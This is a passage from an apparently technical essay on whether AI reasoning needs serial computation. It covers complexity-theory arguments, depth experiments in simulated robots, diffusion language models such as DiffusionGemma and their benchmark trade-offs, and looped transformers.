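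For problems inside P, the hypothesis depends on the conjecture that NC and P differ. This is a fairly small risk, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) relies on similar conjectures to argue that serial reasoning can be a bottleneck. It is much less certain that the tasks people care about are inherently serial. Liu and colleagues name four kinds of task that they believe are, and their arguments vary a lot in strength.

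### Rule 110

The best case is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay the same. The name comes from the table of outcomes:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
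| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) explains, the bottom line is the number 110 in binary. Starting from a single 1, with zeros on both sides, the rule produces these rows:

| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 |
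| 6 | 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| 7 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 |

With one processor per cell, a row of any width takes one step to compute. But each row depends on the one above it, so computing row 1,000 this way takes 1,000 steps.

Some automata have a shortcut. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. To get row 1,024, we can apply the same rule once to the starting row, but compare the cells 1,024 places to the left and right instead of the immediate neighbours. This works for any power of two, so we can reach row 1,000 in six jumps.

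Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 110. Matthew Cook proved that it can imitate any Turing machine if the starting row encodes the machine and its tape. Liu and colleagues infer from this that prediction has to go row by row, but the inference also depends on how many rows the imitation takes. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) explains that researchers originally assumed the imitation took exponential time. If 100 steps of a Turing machine took 2¹⁰⁰ rows, a fast way to predict Rule 110 would hardly help anyone predict the machine. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods then showed that a polynomial number of rows is enough. Predicting Rule 110 is therefore P-complete, as *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) notes, and inherently serial if NC and P differ.

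Stephen Wolfram, who devised the numbering of these rules, calls a process computationally irreducible if running it is the only way to learn what it does. This is a stronger and vaguer claim than P-completeness, which allows modest speed-ups, such as using the lookup tables that advance a Turing machine ten steps at a time, which also work for Rule 110.

P-completeness also describes only the hardest starting rows. The example's starting row, with its single 1, isn't one of them, since Wolfram reported in 2002 that its pattern becomes regular after about 2,780 rows, and a formula could replace the simulation from then on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that typical cases of a serial problem may have parallel solutions.

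### Colliding balls

Liu and colleagues base their argument about the motion of many bodies on a billiard-ball computer that Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed on paper in 1982. In this computer, two paths cross at a point. If balls arrive on both paths at once, they collide and leave along two new paths, but a ball that arrives alone goes straight on. A ball on one of the new paths therefore means that both balls arrived, so the crossing acts as an AND gate. Mirrors can steer balls from one gate to the next to form any circuit, so predicting where the balls end up is at least as hard as the circuit value problem.

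This proves seriality for ideal balls and carefully placed mirrors, again if NC and P differ. Larger circuits need more balls, so the proof doesn't cover the five balls in a box that Liu and colleagues use as an example. Real balls would also soon leave their planned paths. If each collision multiplies an error by ten, an error of one part in a billion becomes as large as the quantity itself after nine collisions. No computer, serial or parallel, could predict the outcome from measurements of that accuracy.

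Often nobody needs the exact outcome. Liu and colleagues point out that physicists can predict the temperature and pressure of the air in a room without following its particles. They suggest replacing tasks that are too serial for the available models with coarser ones like this. The advice is sensible, but it means that the serial depth of "predicting the room" depends on what someone wants to know about it.

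The gwern.net comment *hardware hedging* claims that most important scientific problems are highly serial and that deep learning is the exception. But many of these problems also involve a lot of work that can be done in parallel. A weather forecast, for example, has to advance through time in small steps, but each step updates millions of places at once.

Liu and colleagues extend the argument to video. A model that tracks every object's position and speed can predict the next frame with little computation. If it loses track of objects that leave the picture, it has to reconstruct every collision since they left. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why generated videos often break the laws of physics. Their argument is by analogy, and gaps in the training data could produce the same mistakes.

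### Sequential decisions

For decisions, Liu and colleagues prove a new theorem about a game built around a circuit with alternating layers of AND and OR gates. Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis showed in 1988 that finding the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1 is P-complete, even if the answer only has to be right to within a constant factor. The game turns this problem into a choice:

1. The player sees the circuit and a separate chain of k gates, all of which output 1.
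2. The player picks a gate from either the circuit or the chain, and the other one disappears.
3. The player may then pick more gates, one per turn.
4. If every picked gate outputs 1, the reward is the depth of the deepest one. Otherwise it is zero.

If the deepest such gate in the circuit is at depth 300, a perfect player chooses the circuit over a chain of 256 gates but not over a chain of 512. We can run the player at the same time on games with chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the point where its choice switches gives the depth to within a factor of two. A player that always earned at least 10% of the best possible reward would still give the depth to within a constant factor, though a larger one. If such a player chose its moves by a fast parallel method, we could use it to solve a P-complete problem quickly in parallel. So if NC and P differ, every fast parallel method earns less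 than 10% of the best reward in some game, and the same holds for any other percentage.

The theorem shows that settling for approximate answers doesn't always remove the need for serial computation. But the game is artificial, because the player has to analyse a logic circuit that could be arbitrarily complicated. Liu and colleagues conjecture that similar difficulties are common in reinforcement learning, but they don't prove it for any ordinary task.

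They also argue that learning to make good decisions is serial. The usual methods estimate a strategy's total reward by playing it through, and reaching turn 1,000 generally requires simulating the 999 turns before it. Playing many games in parallel makes the average more accurate but doesn't shorten any game. This argument is plausible but relies on a comparison with Rule 110 and colliding bodies.

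Liu and colleagues list several ways around their theorem. A program can simulate the consequences of each move before choosing, which adds serial steps. Its users may tolerate terrible results if these are rare enough. A long training run may also find a strategy that needs only a few steps per decision. The theorem doesn't exclude this last possibility, because it covers only circuits that a simple program can generate, and nobody can generate a trained network's weights that easily. Theorists generally doubt that any shallow network of polynomial size could solve every case of a P-complete problem, however long the training, but a trained network only has to handle the cases it meets.

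### Mathematical questions

The argument about mathematics is the weakest of the four. The solution to a school word problem can be drawn as a graph in which each quantity depends on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues note that working through such a graph resembles a P-complete problem, the circuit value problem with arithmetic gates instead of logic gates. They conclude that mathematical question answering is probably serial too.

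The resemblance doesn't prove that math problems require serial computation, because the graphs in real questions may be easy to evaluate in parallel. Problems in GSM8K, the set of school problems the paper discusses, take only two to eight steps. Evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations both have fast parallel methods. A word problem could be written to encode any circuit, but it wouldn't appear on an exam. For competition mathematics, the evidence for the hypothesis comes from benchmarks on which one long chain of thought beat voting among shorter ones, and later studies disagree about how general that result is.

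### Depth and width in simulated robots

Liu and colleagues ran no experiments. Their main evidence about depth comes from *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, in which Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals without demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. A critic network learned to recognise which later states belonged to the same attempt as a given action, and an actor network learned to choose actions that the critic associated with the goal.

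Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues compared networks of four layers with networks of up to 64, and scored each robot by how long it stayed near its goal. The deeper networks scored two to five times as high at moving objects with a robot arm, and over 50 times as high on some tasks with a humanoid body. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 it walked upright. In a maze, a robot with a 256-layer network learned to vault a wall in its way.

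Extra width helped less than extra depth. On three tasks, including the humanoid, an eight-layer network with 256 units per layer beat the widest four-layer networks. Liu and colleagues say the widest had 4,096 units per layer, although Wang and colleagues mention 2,048 in their text. By their count, a four-layer network of width 2,048 has about 35 million weights and a 32-layer network of width 256 has about two million, so the deeper networks didn't win by being larger.

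Still, the results don't show that walking is inherently serial. Complexity theory concerns how depth must grow with the size of a problem, so it doesn't predict how four layers will compare with eight. Extra depth also didn't help, or made performance worse, with temporal-difference learning, an older family of training methods. One of these methods, SAC, used a standard shallow network and did about as well in the two humanoid mazes as the new method did with 64 layers. A shallow network can therefore represent reasonably good behaviour in those mazes, and at least part of the difficulty is in learning it.

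Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same recorded experience. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when a deep network had collected the experience, but both did badly when a shallow network had collected it, so part of the benefit of depth came from better exploration. They found little benefit from depth when they trained on a fixed set of existing data. Most of these comparisons used only three training runs per setting.

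Language models may even benefit more from width than from depth. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) argues that transformers should be wider instead of deeper, and reports tests on models with up to seven billion parameters. It objects that proofs of the need for depth concern worst-case functions, not typical language. But its models lacked some techniques that make deep networks easier to train, and it judges them mainly by their average prediction error on text, which could hide an improvement on the few tokens that need long reasoning. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) lists several experiments in which depth helped with Sudoku and mathematics, but says no theory yet predicts the relative gains from depth and width at a fixed amount of computation.

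### Search in Hex

In Hex, two players place stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023), in which programs played better the more positions they examined before each move, however much training they had received. The programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and uses the results so far to decide which to explore next.

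Liu and colleagues treat each added position as a serial step of lookahead. But a larger search also requires more total work, and programs can do much of it in parallel. In 2016, the version of the Go program AlphaGo that spread its search over many machines won 77% of its games against the version that ran on one machine. Finding the best move in Hex on boards of any size is PSPACE-complete, which probably puts it outside P. By Liu and colleagues' own account, total work is likely to matter more than serial depth for such problems.

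Training can also replace search. Andy Jones found in 2021 that a Hex program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to predict how a strong chess program would rate each position. Without searching, the transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. The chess program had done the serial work once, before any of the games, by searching billions of positions to produce the training data, and the transformer could reuse the results in a single pass.

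Liu and colleagues accept that much of machine learning consists of finding shortcuts, but reply that any task has a limited number of them and that whatever remains still needs serial steps. This is true by definition, but it leaves open how much remains in any particular task.

### Recognition and the history of deep learning

Another objection is that most of intelligence is recognition, which people do in about a hundred sequential neural steps. Liu and colleagues agree that many perceptual tasks are parallel and place them in TC0. Their claim is about the reasoning and planning that build on perception.

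This complicates one of their historical arguments. They say that machine learning has repeatedly overcome obstacles by adding serial computation, and their first example is image recognition, where deep networks succeeded and wide three-layer ones did not. If recognition is a parallel task, depth must have helped for some other reason, perhaps because deep networks can express the same function with fewer weights. The same could be true of the robots. Replacing recurrent networks with transformers went the other way, removing serial steps and making much larger models practical. Liu and colleagues admit that not every advance fits the pattern.

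They also tried to extend their theory from running a model to training one, but report that they failed. They call for benchmarks that vary the ratio of serial to parallel computation on real tasks, to measure the effect that their examples can only suggest. Such tests are slow to run for the most serial designs. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, which adopts the hypothesis for a recurrent model trained on data about improving code and fixing bugs, describes its workload as close to the worst case for current chips. The chips mostly wait for memory and for the previous step, and better software can do little to stop training time from growing with sequence length.

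## Generating text in parallel and out of order

Liu and colleagues want models to take more steps in a row, but developers of diffusion language models think that current models take too many because they write one token at a time. A diffusion model fills in or corrects many tokens at once over repeated passes. In *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) argue that writing from left to right is slow, leaves chips idle, prevents the model from using later words to choose earlier ones, and makes early mistakes permanent.

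### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument about mistakes in 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off every correct path, independently of the other tokens. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004% chance of being correct. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

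The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. But at each token, an answer on the right path could have a 1% chance of leaving it, and an answer off the path a 10% chance of returning. The chance of being on the path would then settle at 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%, however long the answer gets.

Models do sometimes recover from an early mistake. In an example from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, Google's Gemma 4 had to give the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² before any reasoning. It wrote −1, which it couldn't erase, but then worked through the steps and corrected its answer to −25.

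Gemma 4 also scored 88.3% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, and its answers averaged 7,207 tokens across seven benchmarks, including AIME. At that length, LeCun's formula would require e to be about one in 58,000. Either fatal errors are very rare or the model repairs many of them. The formula applies to any process of n steps that never corrects itself, not only to left-to-right writing.

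### The path task

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argued in 2024 that a deeper problem lies in how models learn. In their task, several arms lead out from a central point. The model gets all the links in random order, the central point, and the far end of one arm, and has to write the path between those two points.

During training, the model is given the correct earlier points on the path and predicts the next one. Once it has the first point of the right arm, the rest are easy, because each point has only one onward link. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models quickly learned to follow these links. After that, the later points no longer helped them learn the hard part, choosing the arm. When the models had to write the path themselves, they chose an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time.

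Checking answers afterwards doesn't teach the model to choose the right arm. The failure isn't due to a lack of serial depth, because a transformer can trace an arm back from its end by combining links in pairs. The same models succeeded when they wrote the path backwards, which makes every step a simple lookup. Some also succeeded when they learned to predict the whole path without being given its earlier points. Arvid Frydenlund later showed that models can learn the task with ordinary next-token training in other set-ups.

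### From translation to diffusion

Researchers were trying to generate text in parallel well before these criticisms, mainly for speed. In 2018 Jiatao Gu and colleagues published a translation system that produced every word of a sentence at once. It was about ten times faster than a comparable transformer but less accurate. One difficulty was that a sentence often has several good translations. "Thank you" can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, and a system that predicts both words at once may produce "Danke Dank". In 2019 Marjan Ghazvininejad and colleagues reduced such errors by repeatedly blanking out the words to which their model gave the lowest probability and predicting them again.

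Diffusion turns this kind of repeated correction into a general method. It first worked well for images. Researchers add random noise to a picture in small steps and train a network to reverse the process, so that the network can turn pure noise into a new picture. Text requires a different kind of noise, and there are two common choices.

During training, masked diffusion replaces a random share of each text's tokens, from none to all of them, with a blank marker, and the model predicts the missing tokens. To write, the model starts with only blanks and fills in some of them on each pass. The simplest version can't revise a token after filling it in, because its training texts contain blanks but no wrong tokens. Newer systems therefore turn some of the filled-in tokens back into blanks.

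Uniform-noise diffusion replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. The model must work out which tokens are wrong and what should replace them, so it can revise any token at any time. Kuleshov and colleagues report that masked models usually learn faster and predict text better, while uniform-noise models can generate text faster.

Discrete diffusion models first matched the quality of small autoregressive models in 2024. By some estimates they needed 16 times as much training computation to predict text equally well, though later work has narrowed the gap.

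### Tokens chosen at the same moment

On each pass, a diffusion model outputs a separate list of probabilities for every position. The software then picks a token at each position without regard to its picks elsewhere. Kuleshov and colleagues give "she sell" as an example of what can go wrong. Suppose the text should read "she sells" with a probability of 60% and "they sell" with a probability of 40%. A perfect model gives "she" 60% in the first position and "sells" 60% in the second. But independent picks produce these results:

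| Text | Correct probability | Probability with independent picks |
|---|---|---|
| she sells | 60% | 36% |
| they sell | 40% | 16% |
| she sell | 0% | 24% |
| they sells | 0% | 24% |

Almost half the results are ungrammatical, although the model's probabilities for each position are exactly right. A better network can't fix this if it still has to choose both words in one pass. With two passes, it can choose "she" first and then give "sells" a probability of 100%. Words that depend on each other therefore have to be chosen serially even in a parallel system, and the speed of diffusion depends on how many words the model can choose at once without making such errors.

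### How DiffusionGemma works

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma (2026) is a uniform-noise model. Its developers started from the finished weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B and retrained them, using less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training. It writes in blocks of 256 tokens:

1. The block starts as 256 random tokens.
2. The model processes the whole block and gives probabilities for every position.
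3. The software picks a token at each position and ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is. It keeps the most certain picks until their total entropy reaches a small limit.
4. It replaces all other tokens with new random ones and runs the model again. It also feeds in a weighted average of the tokens the model was considering at each position, so the next pass has more to work with than the picks alone.
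5. It stops when the model is nearly certain of the whole block and its top choices haven't changed since the previous pass, or after 48 passes.

The limit in step 3 prevents most clashes. If the model gives many tokens a probability of 99.9%, the software can keep roughly ten of them before it reaches the limit. At 99%, it keeps two. In the "she sells" example, both positions are far too uncertain, so the software keeps one and leaves the other for the next pass.

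Attention within the block is non-causal, so each position can attend to later ones. The prompt and the finished blocks keep the causal mask, so the software can store their keys and values instead of recomputing them on every pass. The model can't change a finished block, so it still generates longer answers from left to right, 256 tokens at a time.

A 256-token block takes about 12 passes on average, plus one to store the result, or about 20 tokens per pass. Each pass over 256 positions takes 3.2 times as long on the chip as a one-token pass in Gemma 4. The increase is far smaller than 256-fold because much of a one-token pass is spent reading weights. The larger pass reads more weights, since 256 tokens use about 84 experts in each layer instead of eight.

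DiffusionGemma takes 13.6 milliseconds per pass and generates nearly 1,500 tokens a second on one H100 chip. Gemma 4 generates 204, or 303 with speculative decoding. DiffusionGemma does more total work because it processes each position about 13 times, which is worthwhile when the chip would otherwise be idle. With about 32 simultaneous users, the chip is already busy, and Gemma 4 starts to produce more tokens in total than DiffusionGemma.

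The number of passes varies with the text. DiffusionGemma needs about nine per block for simple programming exercises and 17 for competitive programming problems. It can finish rigidly formatted text in two or three passes.

Much of the speed comes from a second stage of training, which rewards good answers and teaches the model to reach them in fewer passes. This stage raised the model's output from five tokens per pass to nearly 20. Before this stage, the model often got stuck repeating the same tokens when the software limited it to 48 passes, and the finished model still does this occasionally.

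### What the speed costs

DiffusionGemma can also generate one token at a time with the same weights, so the two methods can be compared. The table shows Google's own measurements, with written reasoning switched on. Mercury 2 is Inception's closed diffusion model, run here at its high reasoning setting. LLaDA 2.1 Flash is an open diffusion model with 100 billion weights.

| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | Mercury 2 | LLaDA 2.1 Flash |
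|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 96.5 | 45.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 91.7 | 80.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 68.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 39.4 |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 | 48.9 | – |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 204 | 1,479 | 600 | 375 |

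Diffusion barely lowers scores on school mathematics but lowers them by 19 points on competition mathematics. When the model writes one token at a time, it recovers 15 of those points, so most of the loss comes from how it writes and not from damage to its weights.

We'd expect this pattern if hard problems need serial depth, but the comparison doesn't isolate depth. Across seven benchmarks, DiffusionGemma wrote an average of 4,001 tokens in about 270 passes. It used 5,184 passes when writing one token at a time. However, the diffusion answers are shorter, tokens written simultaneously can clash and cause errors, and the second stage of training favoured speed. The developers also blame a short first stage of training and design choices inherited from Gemma 4.

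Mercury 2 beat Gemma 4 on competition mathematics and programming, so diffusion doesn't rule out strong reasoning. However, Inception hasn't disclosed Mercury 2's size, and Google could only estimate its speed through a public service. LLaDA's results are hard to interpret because it scored 80% on competition mathematics but only 45% on school problems. The low score may reflect the test set-up more than the model's ability. LLaDA's speed was also measured on eight newer chips rather than one H100.

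### How many passes a text needs

The number of passes a diffusion model needs depends on whether error is measured per token or over the whole text, according to *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025). They studied masked diffusion on simple artificial languages. If each token depends only on the few before it, a fixed number of passes brings the average error per token close to the minimum, however long the text is. But they constructed a language for which the number of passes must grow in proportion to the text's length to get the whole text right.

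A rough calculation shows how a text can be fluent and still contain errors. If neighbouring tokens clash 1% of the time, a text of 1,000 tokens will read well on the whole, but its chance of containing no clash is about 0.004%. This applies the arithmetic of LeCun's formula to diffusion. A few odd words may not matter in an essay, but one wrong number can ruin a calculation. In experiments on school mathematics, Feng and colleagues found that correct solutions needed many passes, while fluent text needed relatively few.

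*Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) questions how useful the favourable result is. If each token depends on the four before it, the guarantee requires roughly 4,000 passes, which is more than the number of tokens in most texts. The paper offers a different bound, in which doubling the number of passes roughly halves the error, up to about one pass per token. The error in this bound is larger when each token reveals more about the others.

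### Diffusion models and TC0

Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a diffusion model can solve only problems in TC0 if each pass is in TC0, no matter how many passes it makes. This limit holds even though the passes run one after another and so seem to add serial depth. If DiffusionGemma's 30 layers run 48 times, the chain is 1,440 layers long.

Their proof starts from an earlier theorem about how quickly diffusion converges. With T passes, the error is at most a constant times

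(d/T) × (log T)³ + s × √(log T).

Here s measures how far the network is from an ideal denoiser, and d is the dimension of the output, roughly the number of independent ways correct outputs can vary. If d stays fixed and s is small, some fixed number of passes gives the right answer more than half the time, even as the question gets longer. Each pass is a TC0 computation, so a fixed number of passes is too.

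The model's answer also depends on random noise, which an ordinary circuit doesn't have. Liu and colleagues therefore run many copies with different noise and take a majority vote. If each copy is right 60% of the time, about 3,500 copies are enough to guarantee that some fixed choice of noise makes the vote correct for every 100-bit question. The proof doesn't show how to find that choice, so it applies to a version of TC0 whose circuits may be hard to construct.

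The proof's most important condition is that the output has a fixed dimension. The proof therefore covers a model that produces only a yes or no, but not one that writes out more reasoning for longer problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, though they say that language models so far show little sign of benefiting much from extra passes. As evidence, they cite a 2021 diffusion model that predicted text about equally well with 32 steps as with 1,024. But Feng and colleagues would expect few passes to be enough when models are measured on average prediction. The proof also assumes that noise is added to continuous numbers, as in image models, while DiffusionGemma replaces whole tokens.

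The theorem applies only if training brings the network close to an ideal denoiser, which is a stricter condition than it seems. On the first pass the model receives only the question and pure noise, so an ideal denoiser has to predict the answer from the question alone. A network that can do this when there is a single correct answer has already solved the problem in one pass. No network of this kind can come close to the ideal for a problem outside TC0, so the theorem doesn't apply to such problems. Liu and colleagues accept that a network far from the ideal could in principle use its passes to carry out any computation.

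### Imitating chain of thought

Svete and Sabharwal (2025) found a similar restriction for text in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*. A masked model that fills blanks in random order and predicts every blank perfectly can't solve anything that a single pass couldn't. The answer might come first in the random order, so the model has to be able to predict it without any intermediate steps.

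They then let the model choose which blanks to fill and revise what it has written. It can then simplify an arithmetic expression step by step, as in a chain of thought, without ever having to guess the answer from the original expression. This makes extra passes much more useful:

| Passes for input length N | What an idealised masked model can solve |
|---|---|
| Constant | Only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve without majority gates |
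| Proportional to log N | The five cups and any other system with a fixed number of states |
| Any fixed power of log N | Exactly the problems in NC |
| Any polynomial in N | Exactly the problems in P |

Such a model can solve the five-cup problem by combining the shuffles in pairs, so 1,000 shuffles take about ten rounds instead of the 1,000 tokens of a chain of thought. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a chain of thought with only about log N tokens can't solve the problem.

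Masked diffusion can also imitate a chain of thought by filling in one token per pass. It needs no more passes than the chain has tokens, but for a question of N tokens and a chain of T tokens, the construction uses about (N + T)² extra positions, or four million when both are 1,000. The extra positions reproduce the effect of a causal mask, which the model's attention lacks. A diffusion model with a causal mask wouldn't need them.

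Parallel writing doesn't help with P-complete problems such as circuit value, unless P equals NC. Svete and Sabharwal conclude that ordinary chain of thought solves these problems more efficiently, because the model can store and reuse its earlier results. They ran no experiments, and they suspect the choice of blanks that their proofs rely on would be hard for transformers to learn.

Both theorems allow a diffusion model to gain serial depth, but only if it writes intermediate results into the text and delays the answer until they are ready. Passes that only refine an answer of fixed size add much less depth.

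### Whether free order helps reasoning

The best evidence for generating in any order comes from puzzles. In Sudoku, the easiest blank can be anywhere, so filling in the board from left to right forces the model to guess. Jiacheng Ye and colleagues reported in 2024 that a small diffusion model solved all of its test puzzles, compared with 20.7% for an autoregressive model. In 2025, Jaeyeon Kim and colleagues raised a masked model's accuracy on Sudoku from under 7% to about 90% just by letting it choose which blanks to fill first.

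DiffusionGemma solved no Sudoku puzzles at first but 84% after further training on them, and the number of passes fell from 41 to 11. Google didn't report results for Gemma 4 with the same training, so this doesn't show how much generating out of order contributed.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) examines how the model's predictions change from pass to pass. When asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and to state the answer before its reasoning, the model first favoured 9. It changed the answer to 8 after filling in the reasoning later in the text. When writing code, it often settled the main loop before the variables and comments that come earlier in the program.

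Generating tokens in any order didn't always help. Sometimes the model assigned too high a probability to a wrong answer before the reasoning was finished, and failed to correct it. This was common when the right answer had a different number of tokens from the wrong one, because correcting it would mean shifting every later token. An autoregressive model can avoid the problem by generating the reasoning before the answer.

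Engels and colleagues also gave the model a Collatz sequence, in which an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd number n by 3n + 1. The model couldn't guess more than one number ahead. Non-causal attention doesn't help here, because the later numbers contain no information until the model has worked out the earlier ones.

Some 2026 evidence suggests that letting a model generate text in any order harms general reasoning. Zanlin Ni and colleagues reported in January that diffusion models with this freedom postpone uncertain words, such as "therefore", where an argument could go several ways. By the time the model fills in such a word, the surrounding text has largely determined it. As a result, repeated attempts at mathematics and programming problems explored fewer approaches and solved fewer of the problems than attempts in left-to-right order. Other researchers have found that masked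 models often write roughly from left to right when they fill in their most confident tokens first.

DiffusionGemma's benchmarks don't isolate the effect of generation order, because its diffusion mode differs from its one-token mode in speed as well as order. A fairer test would give both orders the same number of passes. The closest comparison uses the model after its first stage of training, when it could take up to 192 passes to generate 256 tokens and finalized little more than one token per pass. It was still somewhat worse than Gemma 4 at advanced reasoning and coding, but it had also received far less training in generating text this way.

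## Models that loop or feed back their hidden state

A model that reasons in writing can send a result back to its first layer only as a token, which carries little information. Researchers have tried two ways around this limit. A model can run the same layers several times before it writes a token, or it can pass the top layer's hidden state (the list of numbers the layer computes at a position) directly to the next position. Both methods bring back recurrence, which the 2017 transformer design left out.

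### Two places for a loop

A transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid with a column for each token, in reading order, and a row for each layer, with the first layer at the bottom. In an ordinary transformer, information moves up a column, or up and to the right into later columns, but never down. A looped transformer adds an arrow from the top of each column back to its bottom. The software runs this loop several times before it picks the next token, which effectively makes the column taller. A model with feedback across tokens has an arrow from the top of each column to the bottom of the next one.

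The table compares the designs for a model with three layers that writes two tokens.

| Design | Layers in a row | What returns to layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1, 2, 3, then 1, 2, 3 | The token |
| Looped transformer, two loops | 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, then 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 | The hidden state within a token, but only the token between columns |
| Feedback across tokens | 1, 2, 3, then 1, 2, 3 | The token and the hidden state |

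Looping adds depth to each token. Feedback across tokens leaves the depth as it was but sends much more information along the chain.

### Looping the layers

Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced looping to transformers in 2018 with the Universal Transformer. It applies one layer repeatedly to all positions, and a small extra network determines when to stop at each position. On questions about short stories, it ran an average of 2.3 steps per position when the answer depended on one sentence and 3.8 when it depended on three. When copying strings ten times longer than those in its training data, it got 91% of the symbols right, compared with 53% for an ordinary transformer.

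In 2019, Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun took looping to its limit. Their deep equilibrium model uses a numerical equation solver, rather than a set number of loops, to find the fixed point of a layer f, which is the output z that satisfies z = f(z, x) for input x.

Training such a model requires only the fixed point, not the steps that led to it. Suppose the layer computes z = wz + x, with w = 0.5 and x = 1. Starting from z = 0, repetition gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. The fixed point is x/(1 − w), so its derivative with respect to w is x/(1 − w)² = 4, which can be calculated without the intermediate steps. By not storing those steps, Bai and colleagues cut training memory by up to 88%. Their model predicted text about as well as a comparable transformer, but training took two to three times as long because the solver's steps have to run in sequence.

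In February 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues scaled up looping with Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers encode the text, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the prediction. The block starts from random numbers and receives the encoded text again on every loop. Training used a random number of loops, averaging 32, and backpropagated through only the last eight to save memory. With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

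Huginn's scores on easy science questions levelled off after a few loops, while its scores on school mathematics kept rising for longer. It solved almost no mathematics problems with one loop and up to 42% with 32, writing out its working in both cases. This gap overstates the benefit of looping, since a model trained for 32 loops would probably do badly with one anyway. In a fairer comparison early in training, Huginn solved about five times as many of these problems as an ordinary model with the same number of weights and the same training data, but it used far more computation per token.

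ByteDance's Ouro models, also from 2025, have up to 2.6 billion weights and run all their layers four times. Their developers reported that the models matched ordinary ones with up to 12 billion weights. In controlled tests, looping helped a model combine the facts it had, but didn't help it store more. We'd expect this if storing facts takes weights and combining them takes steps.

Larger models have used fewer loops. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, the Chinese model Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without the extra memory, but nearly doubles the computation. Its developers found that more than two passes brought hardly any gain and made training much slower.

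The largest looped model with a published design is probably GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, the company adapted a trained model with 750 billion weights to run a block of 28 layers twice. Z.ai had found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones for the same computation. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, adapting the trained model improved it noticeably and added about 10% to the training cost. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 is as capable as models with two to three trillion weights, but nobody had tested this independently when the article appeared. According to the article, the model also tends to reason and recheck its work for too long, so looping doesn't necessarily make written reasoning shorter.

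Running a trained model's layers again without further training improves it only slightly, if at all. A 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues reported a gain of 2.6 percentage points on a broad knowledge test for a model with four billion weights, and at most 1.1 points for one with 30 billion. *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, by the small Lithuanian company Digisensus, tried dozens of settings on models with 27 and 125 billion weights and found no gain beyond chance.

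Training with many loops can be unstable because the loops share weights. *DeepLoop* points out that a small change to the weights affects every loop, so the effects add up. It proposes a rule for shrinking these effects as the number of loops grows, but tests the rule only on models the size of GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

### State tracking in a looped transformer

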